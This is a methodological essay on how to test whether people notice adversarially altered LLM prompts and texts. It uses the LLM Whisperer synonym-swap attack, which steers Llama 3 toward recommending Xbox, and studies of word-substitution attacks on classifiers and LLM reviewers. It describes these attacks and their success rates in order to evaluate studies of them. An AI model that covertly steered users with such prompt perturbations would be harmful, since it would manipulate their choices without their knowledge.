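# Testing whether people notice adversarially altered prompts and responses: user studies and equivalence tests

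## Why "no significant difference" does not show that a change is invisible

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to an instruction, called the prompt. The reply depends on the exact wording of the prompt, including wording that most people would think unimportant. Some adversarial attacks exploit this by changing a few words so that the answer shifts in a direction the attacker chooses, while the prompt still reads like an ordinary request. The prompt has to read normally because a user who sees that something is off can throw it away. People who present such attacks therefore often claim that readers do not notice the change. Testing that claim requires showing the texts to readers and asking them, because a computed similarity score between two texts cannot establish what people notice.

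*LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who takes a ready-made prompt from a prompt-suggestion service and gives it to a chatbot. One of the paper's unaltered prompts, the base text, asks for "the ultimate video game console" with top-notch graphics, "diverse gaming options" and online connectivity, "suitable for both casual and hardcore gamers". The perturbed text only replaces "ultimate" with "superior", "diverse" with "dissimilar" and "suitable" with "appropriate". Lin and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each version from Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and looked at the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer. Xbox appeared in 18.9 percent of the answers to the base text and 51.8 percent of the answers to the perturbed text. In longer answers, the gap widened to 55.9 percentage points.

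This pair is one of the attack's successes, not a typical result, though an attacker needs only the successful pairs. Across brand prompts that left room for improvement, the average gain was 0.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the model.

The paper's abstract describes the perturbed prompts as "indistinguishable from unaltered prompts by humans". Lin and colleagues supported this with a user study that included equivalence tests, though participants rated this console prompt less clear than its original, probably because of the phrase "dissimilar gaming options". Suppose they had instead run a more familiar kind of study, in which they showed the base text to some readers and the perturbed text to others, asked everyone whether anything about the prompt seemed odd, and compared the noticing rates (the share of each group who said yes). If the difference were not statistically significant, that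 result alone would not show that readers do not notice the change.

They cannot, and the reason has nothing to do with prompts.

### What a significance test can rule out

The ordinary test starts with the null hypothesis that, among readers in general, the noticing rate is exactly the same for both texts. Any two groups of readers will differ a little by chance, so the researcher computes a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, if the p-value is below 0.05, the researcher calls the difference significant and rejects the null hypothesis.

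According to Lakens (2017) in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, a p-value above 0.05 lets us conclude only that the data are not surprising if the null hypothesis is true. The data may be just as unsurprising if the null hypothesis is false, so the result is not a reason to accept it.

A Type 1 error is declaring a difference where none exists, and the 0.05 threshold limits the rate of such errors to 5 percent. A Type 2 error is missing a difference that does exist. No conventional threshold limits the rate of Type 2 errors, which depends on the size of the true difference and the design of the study, especially the number of readers. Power is the probability that a study reaches its intended conclusion when that conclusion is true. An ordinary significance test is intended to show that there is a difference, so its power is the probability of avoiding a Type 2 error.

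Low power makes a study more likely to miss a real difference. This hurts most researchers, who hope to find one, but it helps someone who wants to show that an alteration is invisible, because a Type 2 error looks like success.

### Twenty readers per prompt

In a hypothetical study, 2 of 20 readers find the base text odd, and 6 of 20 other readers find the perturbed text odd. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would split the eight complaints between the groups at least this unevenly. This p-value is about 0.24, which is far from significant.

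Yet the noticing rate in this study tripled, from 10 to 30 percent. What the p-value hides, a confidence interval makes visible. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would cover the true difference in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. Loosely, it is the range of differences with which the data are compatible. For two proportions the simplest version is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) = 0.20 ± 0.24,

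or from about minus 4 to plus 44 percentage points. (The formula is rough when counts are this small. Newcombe's method, which copes better, gives about minus 5 to plus 43.) So the forty readers leave open the possibility that the perturbed text draws slightly fewer complaints than the base text. They also leave open the possibility that it draws complaints from an extra four readers in every ten. Nobody who looked at that interval would write "readers do not notice".

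Now suppose that 10 percent of all readers would object to the base text and 30 percent to the perturbed one, so the alteration is conspicuous. A study with 20 readers per prompt then has a power of about 24 percent, so about three in four such studies would find "no significant difference". With 10 readers per prompt the power drops to about 6 percent, and with 100 it rises above 90 percent. With 3 readers per prompt, Fisher's test cannot reach significance, because even if nobody objects to the base text and all three readers object to the perturbed one, the p-value is 0.10.

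Treating a non-significant result as proof that an attack is invisible rewards weak studies. A study with fewer participants is less likely to detect a real difference. Vague questions and inattentive participants also make a difference harder to detect, because they add noise to the answers.

### An old warning and how often researchers ignore it

The same problem occurs in clinical trials. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, published in the British Medical Journal, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the habit of calling a trial "negative" when it had only failed to find a significant difference. The worst trial they described compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5 percent chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded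 that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The note also gives an example of the mistake's consequences. Pooled results from 24 trials showed that clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack cut mortality by 22 percent. Only 5 of the trials had reached significance separately, and according to Altman and Bland this led to a long delay before doctors recognized the treatment's value.

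The warning has been famous for three decades, with little visible effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. Every article mentioned at least one non-significant result of its own. They estimate that 81 percent of such articles treat the result as showing that the effect is absent (95 percent interval 76 to 85). About 58 percent make the claim about people in general, not just the sample. Only about 5 percent discuss at any length the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

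The 81 percent is probably too high. When an article contained several relevant statements, the researchers picked the one they found most revealing, which was very often the incorrect one. They also drew a fine distinction, counting "X did not predict Y" as a misreading but accepting "we did not find an effect". Two coders agreed on whether a statement was a misreading in only 79 percent of cases, and the two lead authors settled the rest. Still, three earlier surveys of psychology journals that Murphy and colleagues review, with narrower criteria or smaller samples, reported rates of 38, 63 and 72 percent, so the misreading is worryingly common even by the lowest estimate.

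*Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, a survey of 283 articles, found 44 whose titles were based on a non-significant result. Of those titles, 37 (84 percent) stated that there was no effect.

Murphy and colleagues also reported a null result of their own. They had expected the misreading to become rarer between 2009 and 2021, but found no significant change. The odds ratio for 2021 against 2009 was 0.78, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.28, so the misreading could have become much rarer or somewhat more common. They rightly wrote that the study may have lacked the power to detect a change, and asked for more data.

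These surveys cover psychology and animal behaviour, so they don't show whether papers on adversarial text do better. There is no obvious reason to expect that they do, since user studies are often an afterthought in that field. In 2026, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner were still explaining to readers of a leading general science journal, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, that a non-significant result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

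### Different, equivalent or undecided

To tell those two situations apart, a researcher has to set an equivalence margin before anyone sees the data. The margin is the largest difference between conditions that still counts as practically none. Suppose it is 10 percentage points in either direction. Four imaginary studies of the console prompt would then come out as follows.

| Find the base text odd | Find the perturbed text odd | p-value (Fisher) | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Verdict |
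|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.58 | −14 to +54 | undecided |
| 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.24 | −4 to +44 | undecided |
| 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | below 0.001 | +9 to +31 | different |
| 40 of 400 | 44 of 400 | 0.73 | −3 to +5 | equivalent |

The result is "different" when the interval excludes zero, and "equivalent" when the whole interval lies inside the margin. When the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the result is inconclusive and doesn't support a claim that the change is visible or that it is invisible.

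The smallest and largest studies both have high p-values, 0.58 and 0.73, so they would look like the same finding in a paper that reported only significance. But the largest is good evidence that the alteration adds few complaints, while the smallest is nearly worthless as evidence. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, describe this ambiguity, in which a large p-value can come from either a precise measurement of almost no effect or an imprecise measurement of a large one.

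They also caution that a verdict of "different" does not show that the difference is large enough to matter. For example, the interval in the study with 100 readers per prompt excludes zero, so some difference exists. But the interval starts at 9 points, just inside the margin, so the study has not quite shown that the difference matters. Two texts can also be both different and equivalent. If 2,000 readers per prompt produced noticing rates of 10 and 13 percent, the interval would run from about 1 to 5 points. Readers would notice the perturbed text more often, but by an amount that the researcher had declared negligible in advance.

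The conclusion then depends on the margin, which is a better thing to argue about than a p-value. In a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) criticised a trial's conclusion that removing the adenoids was ineffective against ear infections. The confidence interval was compatible with an 18 percent absolute reduction in risk. The trialists had been looking for a reduction of 25 percent, so they might have replied that 18 percent was too little to justify surgery. They may have been right, but they would have had to argue for that openly.

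An equivalence test, most often the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure, reverses the usual null hypothesis. As Lakens (2016) explains in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the researcher starts by assuming that a difference big enough to matter exists, and must reject that assumption with data. Falsely claiming that a change is invisible is then a Type 1 error, with its rate held to 5 percent, and a study with too few readers is inconclusive instead of favouring the attacker.

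## Choosing a measure of noticing

An equivalence test compares two sets of answers, so its result applies only to the question the researcher asked. For example, a shopper who reads the perturbed console prompt might stumble over "dissimilar gaming options" and blame a careless writer. She would have noticed that the phrase is odd but not that somebody swapped a word, and she may never suspect that somebody wants her to buy an Xbox. Whether she counts as having noticed the attack depends on what the researcher asks her.

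### Six claims in one sentence

"Readers do not notice the change" can mean any of the claims below. Here, a null result means that a study was large enough to show that readers gave similar answers for base and perturbed texts or, when asked to tell the two apart, did no better than guessing.

| Claim | Question to ask | A null result supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text reads as well as the base text | "How clear is this prompt?" "How likely are you to use it?" | The change did not make the text worse | Whether anything seemed odd |
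| Nothing stands out | "Did anything about this prompt stand out?" | Unwarned readers do not remark on the change | Whether they would find it if they looked |
| It does not look altered | "Did a person write this, or did a program change some words?" | Readers who look for alterations cannot tell which texts have them | Whether they could with the base text beside it |
| Nobody can locate the altered words | "Mark the words that you think a program changed." | Readers cannot point to the change | Whether they sense that something is wrong |
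| Nobody can tell the two versions apart side by side | "Are these texts the same? If not, which one did a program alter?" | Even direct comparison does not reveal the change | Whether the model's answers look odd |
| The reader suspects no motive | "What do you think this prompt was written to achieve?" | Readers do not see an interested party behind the text | Whether they saw the change itself |

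Ratings of clarity and satisfaction measure quality rather than noticing. Lin and colleagues used eight measures of inconspicuousness, but five of them are ratings of quality: how clear the prompt and the response were, how likely participants were to use each, and how satisfied they were with the response. Another measures whether participants thought the prompt was biased towards a brand. Only two, one for the prompt and one for the response, measure whether anything stood out to participants.

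Quality and noticing are related. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews, some of which a program had altered by replacing words. Readers judged 87 percent of the altered reviews "computer-altered" when they had rated the meaning "not clear", but only 25.5 percent when they had rated it "very clear". They also flagged 21 percent of the unaltered reviews, so most of that 25.5 percent may reflect ordinary suspicion rather than noticing the changes.

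The wording of a rating question can also produce misleading results. Dyrmishi and colleagues were surprised that readers flagged perturbed texts less often when they saw grammar errors in them (45 percent) than when they saw none (73 percent). The effect may be real, but the questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" means no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the two percentages are swapped and the result is no longer surprising. Another of their results is consistent with this mistake. Readers apparently reported fewer errors when the program had changed more words, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

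The side-by-side claim is the strongest, and the word "indistinguishable" in the abstract of *LLM Whisperer* suggests it. The study could not test this claim because each participant saw only one prompt. For a word swap, the claim is false, since readers can see that "ultimate" and "superior" are different words. They may still be unable to tell which version was altered.

Suspicion of a motive is the measure closest to what an attacker worries about. Readers may use a prompt even if they find it clumsy, and may distrust one they find flawless simply because a prompt-suggestion service offered it. Finding that readers don't suspect a motive is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that they failed to notice the altered words.

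### Why "60 percent flagged" is half a result

Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues judged 60 percent of the perturbed texts to be computer-altered. This figure alone doesn't show that readers can tell altered texts from unaltered ones, because someone who flagged 60 percent of all texts at random would also flag about 60 percent of the altered ones. Interpreting it requires the false alarm rate, which is how often readers flag unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues report this rate as the 21 percent mentioned above.

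Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every text seems odd to the reader to some degree, even an unaltered one, because people write odd sentences. If the alteration is perceptible, altered texts feel odder on average, but some unaltered texts still feel odder than some altered ones. The reader settles on a threshold, called the criterion, and answers "altered" whenever the oddness exceeds it. That answer is a hit if the text was altered and a false alarm if it wasn't. A suspicious reader sets a low threshold and so gets more hits and more false alarms.

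Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average oddness of altered and unaltered texts, measured in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero means readers cannot tell the texts apart.

Suppose that readers flag 30 percent of perturbed texts and 20 percent of base texts. Then z(0.30) is −0.52, z(0.20) is −0.84, and d' is about 0.32, which is weak but not nothing. The same two numbers give the criterion:

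c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here c is 0.68. The positive value means that these readers lean towards answering "unaltered", whether or not a text has been altered. Zero would mean no leaning either way.

The next table keeps the hit rate at 60 percent and varies only the false alarm rate.

| Perturbed texts flagged | Base texts flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
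| 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

At the actual false alarm rate of 21 percent, d' in the review study is about 1.05, pooled over all readers and attacks. The readers could tell the texts apart fairly well, but far from perfectly.

Low noticing rates can mislead just as badly. If 10 percent of readers flag the perturbed text and 1 percent flag the base text, d' is 1.04, about the same as in the review study. Yet a researcher could truthfully report that 90 percent of readers saw nothing wrong. And because the two rates differ by only 9 percentage points, the texts would pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin, given enough readers.

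Both numbers are correct. The noticing rates measure how many people will object under the conditions of the study, so they can support a claim about today's unsuspecting users. A claim that the change is imperceptible needs d', which measures how well the same people could tell the texts apart if they had a reason to lower their threshold.

A study should therefore publish both rates, not just the difference between them. The main results table in Lin and colleagues' paper gives answers to the "stood out" question as differences between the groups, of up to 8 percentage points for the prompts. An 8-point difference corresponds to a d' of 0.77 if the rates are 10 and 2 percent, but only 0.20 if they are 54 and 46 percent.

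Percent correct, the average of the hit rate and the share of unaltered texts that readers correctly leave unflagged, doesn't solve the problem. *Perception of Arm Position in Three-Dimensional Space*, a study of how well people sense where their arm is, uses this average for comparison but prefers d', because a bias towards one answer can distort percent correct. A hit rate of 30 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent give 55 percent correct. Rates of 11 and 1 percent give the same score, but their d' is more than three times as large.

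The formula fails when a rate is 0 or 100 percent, such as when none of 20 readers flags the base text, because z has no finite value there. The usual correction adds 0.5 to both the flagged and unflagged counts, which turns 0 of 20 into 0.5 of 21, or 2.4 percent.

### Ways of putting the question

An **open question**, such as "What, if anything, struck you about this prompt?", doesn't hint at what was changed, so it is the only format in which readers can complain about "dissimilar" unprompted. But it misses a lot, because people leave out anything they consider too trivial or too hard to explain. Someone also has to decide which complaints count, preferably without knowing which version the reader saw.

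The **yes/no question** is simpler to score, but it encourages people to answer no when they are unsure. The best evidence for this comes from vision research. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) studied the finding that people who are busy with one task overlook plainly visible things, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. In their first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of 374 participants, 107 said that they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them that there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. Of these 107 participants, 64 percent chose the correct side, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

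In a larger experiment that also measured confidence, even the 204 participants who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group, with a d' of 0.34. In an experiment where a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds, 71 percent of those who were shown the shape said "yes", compared with 7 percent of those who weren't. That gives a c of 0.45, a clear leaning towards "no".

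Nartker and colleagues suggest several reasons why people who noticed something might not say so. They may doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, fear a follow-up question they can't answer, or worry that a "yes" will suggest they neglected their task. Reading a prompt is not much like watching shapes move past, and the text stays on the page. But a reader who faintly dislikes one phrase has much the same reasons to say "no, nothing", so a "no" doesn't prove that the phrase made no impression.

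**Graded confidence** ratings keep some of the information that a yes/no answer loses. Readers rate how sure they are that a program altered the text. Each point on the scale can then be used as a threshold, with its own hit rate and false alarm rate, and the curve through these pairs is called an ROC curve. *Visual processing*, a study of whether people can use visual information that they are not aware of, combined answers and ratings into an eight-point scale and fitted such a curve, using a measure of sensitivity that does not require both kinds of stimulus to vary equally. That measure would be useful for text, because perturbed texts probably vary more in oddness than base texts do. Some word swaps are obvious, while others are hard to spot.

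**Marking words** shows whether readers object to the altered words or to something else. A reader may flag the console prompt because of "top-notch graphics", which was in the original. Readers who may mark as many words as they like can find every altered word by marking the whole text, so the researcher also has to count wrongly marked words. If readers know how many words the program changed and mark that many at random, the share of altered words they find will, on average, equal the share of the text that was altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues told readers the exact number in one part of their study, and readers found 52 percent of the altered words. Some of those texts had up to 40 percent of their words replaced, and at that level random marking would find about 40 percent of the altered words.

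In another part of the study, readers did not know how many words had been altered, and they found 45 percent of them. That figure covers only texts that the reader had flagged, because the questionnaire skipped the marking task for the others. If we count the altered words in unflagged texts as missed, and assume that flagged and unflagged texts had similar numbers of altered words, the share falls to about 27 percent.

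In a **two-alternative forced choice**, the reader sees two texts and must say which one is altered. Nobody needs a threshold for this, since it is enough to pick the odder of the two, and a cautious reader can't hide behind "no". The difference in oddness between the two texts averages d', but both impressions are noisy, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. Working backwards from the share of correct choices gives

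d' = √2 × z(proportion correct).

When people compare two texts and get 55 percent correct, z is 0.126 and d' is about 0.18. In a yes/no task with no bias toward either answer, 55 percent correct corresponds to a d' of 0.25. Having two texts to compare makes the task easier, so the same percentage indicates lower sensitivity.

The formula assumes that readers do not favour one side. In the red-line experiment, participants who had noticed nothing correctly placed 73 percent of the lines on the left and 54 percent of those on the right, so they apparently favoured "left". Nartker and colleagues used a longer version of the formula, which counts "left" answers to left lines as hits and "left" answers to right lines as false alarms, and divides the result by √2. A text study should also put the altered version first for half the readers.

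Some questions with two answers lack this advantage. In another experiment, participants had to say whether an extra line had been red or blue, and 78 percent of those who had seen no line guessed blue. The same problem can arise with text. A researcher might ask readers of the console prompt whether the program changed "top-notch graphics" or "dissimilar gaming options". Most may pick the second, but perhaps they would also have picked "diverse gaming options" because it is the vaguer phrase. Asking readers of the base text the corresponding question would show how much of the success is due to preference.

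In a **same/different task**, the reader sees two texts and says whether they match. Some pairs must be identical so that the study can measure false alarms, which are "different" answers to matching texts. The task amounts to proofreading if both texts are on screen together, and mostly tests memory for wording if they appear one after the other. A same/different task also makes d' harder to compute. *Testing multi-scale processing in the auditory system* points out, for a task with sounds, that participants may judge how large the difference feels and say "different" when it passes some threshold. That judgement contains the noise of both items, so the simple formula for d' understates how far apart they are. The sound study used the simple formula, which is reasonable for comparing conditions within one experiment, but the resulting values should not go in the same table as d' from a yes/no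 task.

### Readers who are looking and readers who are not

Lin and colleagues did not tell participants that anybody might have tampered with a prompt. They advertised a "Chatbot prompting study", asked people to imagine they were shopping, showed them a recommended prompt for at least ten seconds, and then asked for their opinion. Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, began their questionnaire by explaining that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words, without hinting at the kind of replacement.

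These designs represent different threats. The uninstructed reader represents a shopper who copies a prompt from a website and has no reason to examine it. The instructed reader represents a content moderator, a security team checking a prompt library, or the same shopper after a warning. If instructed readers can't tell the texts apart, uninstructed readers are unlikely to. The reverse does not hold, because people who notice nothing while thinking about televisions may do much better when they are looking for alterations.

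This limits what the shopping study can say about defences. Lin and colleagues recommend warning people about prompts from untrusted sources. Whether a warned reader would then spot a bad prompt is a question about instructed readers, and their study had none. (A warning could still work by putting people off such prompts altogether.)

Instructions can also show participants what to look for, instead of only defining it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to spot adversarial changes in photographs of birds. Before the test, they showed participants an untouched image beside a strongly perturbed one, and then another beside a barely perturbed one. Participants identified over 80 percent of the strongest perturbations and missed most of the weakest. The paper concludes that even untrained human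 operators could usually recognise the cause of a failure at the strongest setting. That conclusion is too strong, because participants knew that some images were perturbed and had just seen examples, while an operator in ordinary use would not know to expect perturbations or what they look like.

The proportion of altered items also affects the noticing rate. People who know or guess that most items are altered will lower their threshold for calling an item altered, and the raw rate will rise even if they are no better at spotting alterations. In Redgrave and Czajka's study, four of every five images were perturbed, so a participant who answered "perturbed" every time would have been right 80 percent of the time. They sensibly plot the rate for clean images next to the others. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each reader five altered and five unaltered texts, which does not reward readers for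 suspecting every text.

Each uninstructed reader can give only one usable answer, because being asked "Did anything stand out?" makes them read the next text more critically. Redgrave and Czajka could collect 50 judgements per person, while Nartker and colleagues, with one critical trial per person, needed more than 25,000 people across five experiments. Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and calculated d' as if they came from a single observer, which assumes that everybody has the same threshold. Where thresholds vary, the pooled d' for a yes/no question is too low, which biases a test of invisibility in the attacker's favour.

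A study of uninstructed readers also needs a false alarm rate, and the first treatment in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* provides a way to measure one. One group watched five authentic videos, and another watched four of the same videos and a deepfake, a video that falsely shows a person saying or doing something. Without having received any warning, both groups said whether they had found anything "out of the ordinary", and those who said yes indicated which video they meant. Each "yes" in the authentic group is a false alarm, and the follow-up shows whether people in the other group had picked out the deepfake. The same design would work with five suggested prompts, one of them altered for half the readers.

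### What the reader has already been asked

Participants learn something about a study from every question they read. Lin and colleagues list their questions about the prompt in this order: how likely participants were to use it, how clear it was, whether it was biased towards a certain brand and which one, and whether anything stood out. If participants answered in that order, they had already learned that a prompt might favour a brand before they were asked whether anything stood out, so they were no longer quite like the unsuspecting shoppers they were meant to represent.

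The likely effect is a lower threshold in both groups, which can change the test's result even if sensitivity stays the same. With the same texts and a d' of about 1.05, cautious readers might flag 1 percent of base texts and 10 percent of perturbed ones, a gap of 9 points, while readers made suspicious by an earlier question might flag 21 and 60 percent, a gap of 39 points. Only the first gap would fall within a 10-point margin.

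The study also let participants see the prompt again by hovering over a question. This helps people who have forgotten the wording, but after a question about bias, it also lets them reread the prompt looking for bias, which ordinary users don't do.

Earlier questions may also have the opposite effect, making people less likely to report that they noticed something. Nartker and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to take back an earlier answer. Somebody who has just said a prompt was clear and unbiased may prefer not to add that a phrase in it was strange. Lin and colleagues report no test of question order, so it is unclear which effect was stronger in their study, or whether either was large.

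The safest order starts with the question that reveals least and ends with the one that reveals most. A study of the console prompt could begin with the open question, followed by "Did anything stand out?", a confidence rating, and an open question about the purpose of the prompt. The researcher then discloses that a program may have changed some words, asks whether this text looks altered, and has readers mark the suspicious words or choose between two phrases. The question that mentions brands goes last. Each question needs its own screen, with no way back, so that participants can't revise an earlier answer after seeing a later hint. Only the answers given before the disclosure describe readers who have had no warning. To measure how much the order matters, a researcher can put the brand question first for a random half of the participants and compare their answers with the rest.

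## What readers have noticed in altered text and altered responses

Readers who look for alterations tend to find some of them, even in a study published under a heading to the contrary. The evidence is weaker for readers who are not looking, and weakest for altered chatbot answers. Studies of those answers have mostly not included unaltered answers, which are needed to measure how often people object when nothing has been changed.

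### Rewritten posts and attacked papers

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) asked people whether a post was human-written or AI-altered, with "don't know" as a third option. Participants answered correctly in 49.1 percent of 856 judgments, or 56.5 percent excluding "don't know" answers. The paper calls this only slightly better than guessing, under the heading "Readers Do Not Notice the Alteration".

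The paper's own counts contradict that heading. Participants answered "AI" in 276 of about 642 judgments of altered posts (43.0 percent) and in 48 of about 214 judgments of human-written posts (22.4 percent), so they missed more than half of the altered posts but flagged them almost twice as often as human-written ones. The difference is 21 percentage points (95 percent interval about 14 to 27), and d' is about 0.6. The interval should be somewhat wider if each participant judged several posts.

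This did not show in the percent correct because participants leaned towards answering "human" while three quarters of the judgments concerned altered posts. People with the same leaning who could not tell the posts apart would have been right about 47 percent of the time, so that is the right baseline, rather than 50 percent.

Recognition also depended on the model that had altered the posts. Participants recognised 48.9 percent of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model, and 37.2 percent of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a small open one. Yet they rated Gemma's posts as less trustworthy. Readers can trust a text less without suspecting that a machine altered it, which is one more reason not to use quality ratings to measure noticing.

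These posts were AI rewrites whose words had not been chosen to mislead another model. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) is closer to the attacks in question. It tests whether small changes to a scientific paper can sway language models acting as peer reviewers, and it includes a two-stage study with human readers. Readers first saw a clean paper and a perturbed one and picked the one that looked manipulated. They were then given a single perturbed paper, told which kind of attack had produced it, and asked to highlight the most suspicious paragraph. Synonym swaps were hard to spot even for readers who knew the text had been altered, but stray punctuation was easy to see beside the clean copy.

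That is a harder test than most, though a few swapped words are also easier to miss in a whole paper. A claim that changes are "hard to spot" needs a confidence interval, like any other null result. For example, 11 correct picks out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate from 34 to 74 percent.

### Nine attacks, 378 readers

The most useful evidence on word swaps in short texts is an older study, from 2023, by Dyrmishi and colleagues. It used reviews of films and local businesses, each at most 50 words long. The attacks targeted small classifiers, programs that sort reviews into positive and negative, and an attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's verdict. The changes were not supposed to affect how people judged the review, so the study also asked participants whether it was positive or negative.

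The table gives the results for each attack program. The d' values compare each attack's flagging rate with the rate for the original reviews.

| Attack | Judgments | Correct verdict | Flagged as computer-altered | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 101 | 84.2% | 46.5% | 0.70 |
| BAE | 233 | 55.4% | 50.6% | 0.81 |
| CLARE | 195 | 55.4% | 55.9% | 0.94 |
| IGA | 88 | 87.5% | 59.1% | 1.02 |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9% | 61.5% | 1.08 |
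| BERTAttack | 194 | 71.1% | 63.9% | 1.15 |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8% | 63.9% | 1.15 |
| PWWS | 226 | 74.8% | 65.5% | 1.19 |
| PSO | 222 | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.27 |
| Original reviews | 1,890 | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Readers flagged even the least conspicuous attack more than twice as often as the originals.

Across all attacks, readers judged 71.86 percent of altered reviews correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat the other 28.14 percent as cases where the attack changed what people understood. But readers also misjudged 11 percent of the original reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors.

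BAE and CLARE drew less suspicion than most attacks, but readers did little better than chance when classifying the texts they produced. An attack can look natural while changing what a review means. The same could happen with prompts. A prompt whose request has changed may still read naturally, and a study that measured only whether people noticed the alteration would count it as a success for the attacker.

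The paper reports that readers' verdicts on reviews altered by FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler did not differ significantly from their verdicts on the originals. This does not mean the altered texts escaped suspicion, since readers flagged them between 46.5 and 63.9 percent of the time.

The result does not show that the verdicts were equivalent either, because the 95 percent intervals include accuracy losses of up to 12 points for FGA, 8 each for IGA and TextFooler, and 7 for Kuleshov. With an equivalence margin of 10 points, three of the four would count as equivalent to the originals and FGA would be undecided. With a margin of 5 points, all four would be undecided. Dyrmishi and colleagues also used a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05. That is a sensible way to limit false discoveries across many tests, but it makes "no significant difference" easier to obtain.

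Readers were more suspicious, and found the meaning less clear, when the program had replaced a larger share of the words. The 60 percent figure comes mostly from heavily altered text, since almost two thirds of the judgments concerned reviews in which the program had replaced more than a fifth of the words. An attacker who swaps three adjectives in a prompt should expect less suspicion, though we can't tell from the study how much less.

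Part of the trend may come from the mix of attacks. FGA and IGA never replaced more than 20 percent of the words, so they appear only among the lightly altered texts, and FGA's texts were the least suspicious. Comparing light and heavy versions within each attack would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of how many words it replaced.

The paper also states that the amount of alteration has "no impact" on the verdicts or on the share of altered words that readers found. It bases this on two non-significant correlations, repeating the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Otherwise, the study takes human readers more seriously than most work in its field.

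**How well readers knew English.** Readers with professional proficiency flagged 64.6 percent of altered texts, against 57.0 percent for native speakers and 54.8 percent for people with limited working proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the professional group as more accurate at detecting adversarial text, but that group may just have been more inclined to flag any text. If native speakers had flagged 21 percent of the originals and the professional group 28 percent, for example, both groups would have the same d'. The paper does not break down false alarms by proficiency, so this possibility remains. The results give no sign that native speakers are the obvious choice for a panel meant to spot alterations.

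### What earlier studies had asked

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tabulated the human evaluations in earlier attack papers. Three of the papers had used no participants, and most of the others had between 2 and 20. Only three attack papers included a test of whether the texts looked suspicious to people, with panels of three, three and six members. A panel that small can judge hundreds of texts, but the results give researchers some information about the texts and very little about how much readers differ. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues as an early warning against using automatic scores in place of human judgement. That study had ten participants and covered two attacks.

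The exception was TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or replaces them with similar ones. For *TEXTBUGGER* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues collected 3,177 annotations from 297 paid online workers. The workers labelled film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or harmless, and marked anything suspicious or inappropriate.

Workers correctly labelled 95.5 percent of the untouched texts and 94.9 percent of the altered ones. If the annotations were split about evenly, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly minus 1 to plus 2 points. This convincing null result supports the claim that TextBugger left the meaning intact, which is what the labels measured. It doesn't show whether the workers noticed the alterations.

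Li and colleagues compared how often workers found the errors that TextBugger had added to real reviews and comments with how often they found the errors already there. Workers found 30.1 percent of the added errors and 38.0 percent of the existing ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the changes are inconspicuous.

It shows that the added errors are no more conspicuous than ordinary typos. That might be enough for an attacker posting in a comment section, where typos are normal, but it would not be enough in a polished prompt library. The 30 percent rate is also per error, so the chance of noticing at least one rises with the number of errors. The comments that Li and colleagues attacked needed about six changed words each. If a reader had a 30 percent chance of spotting each one independently, the chance of spotting at least one would be 88 percent. The true figure is probably lower,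 because a careful reader finds several errors and a careless one finds none, but it is still far above 30 percent.

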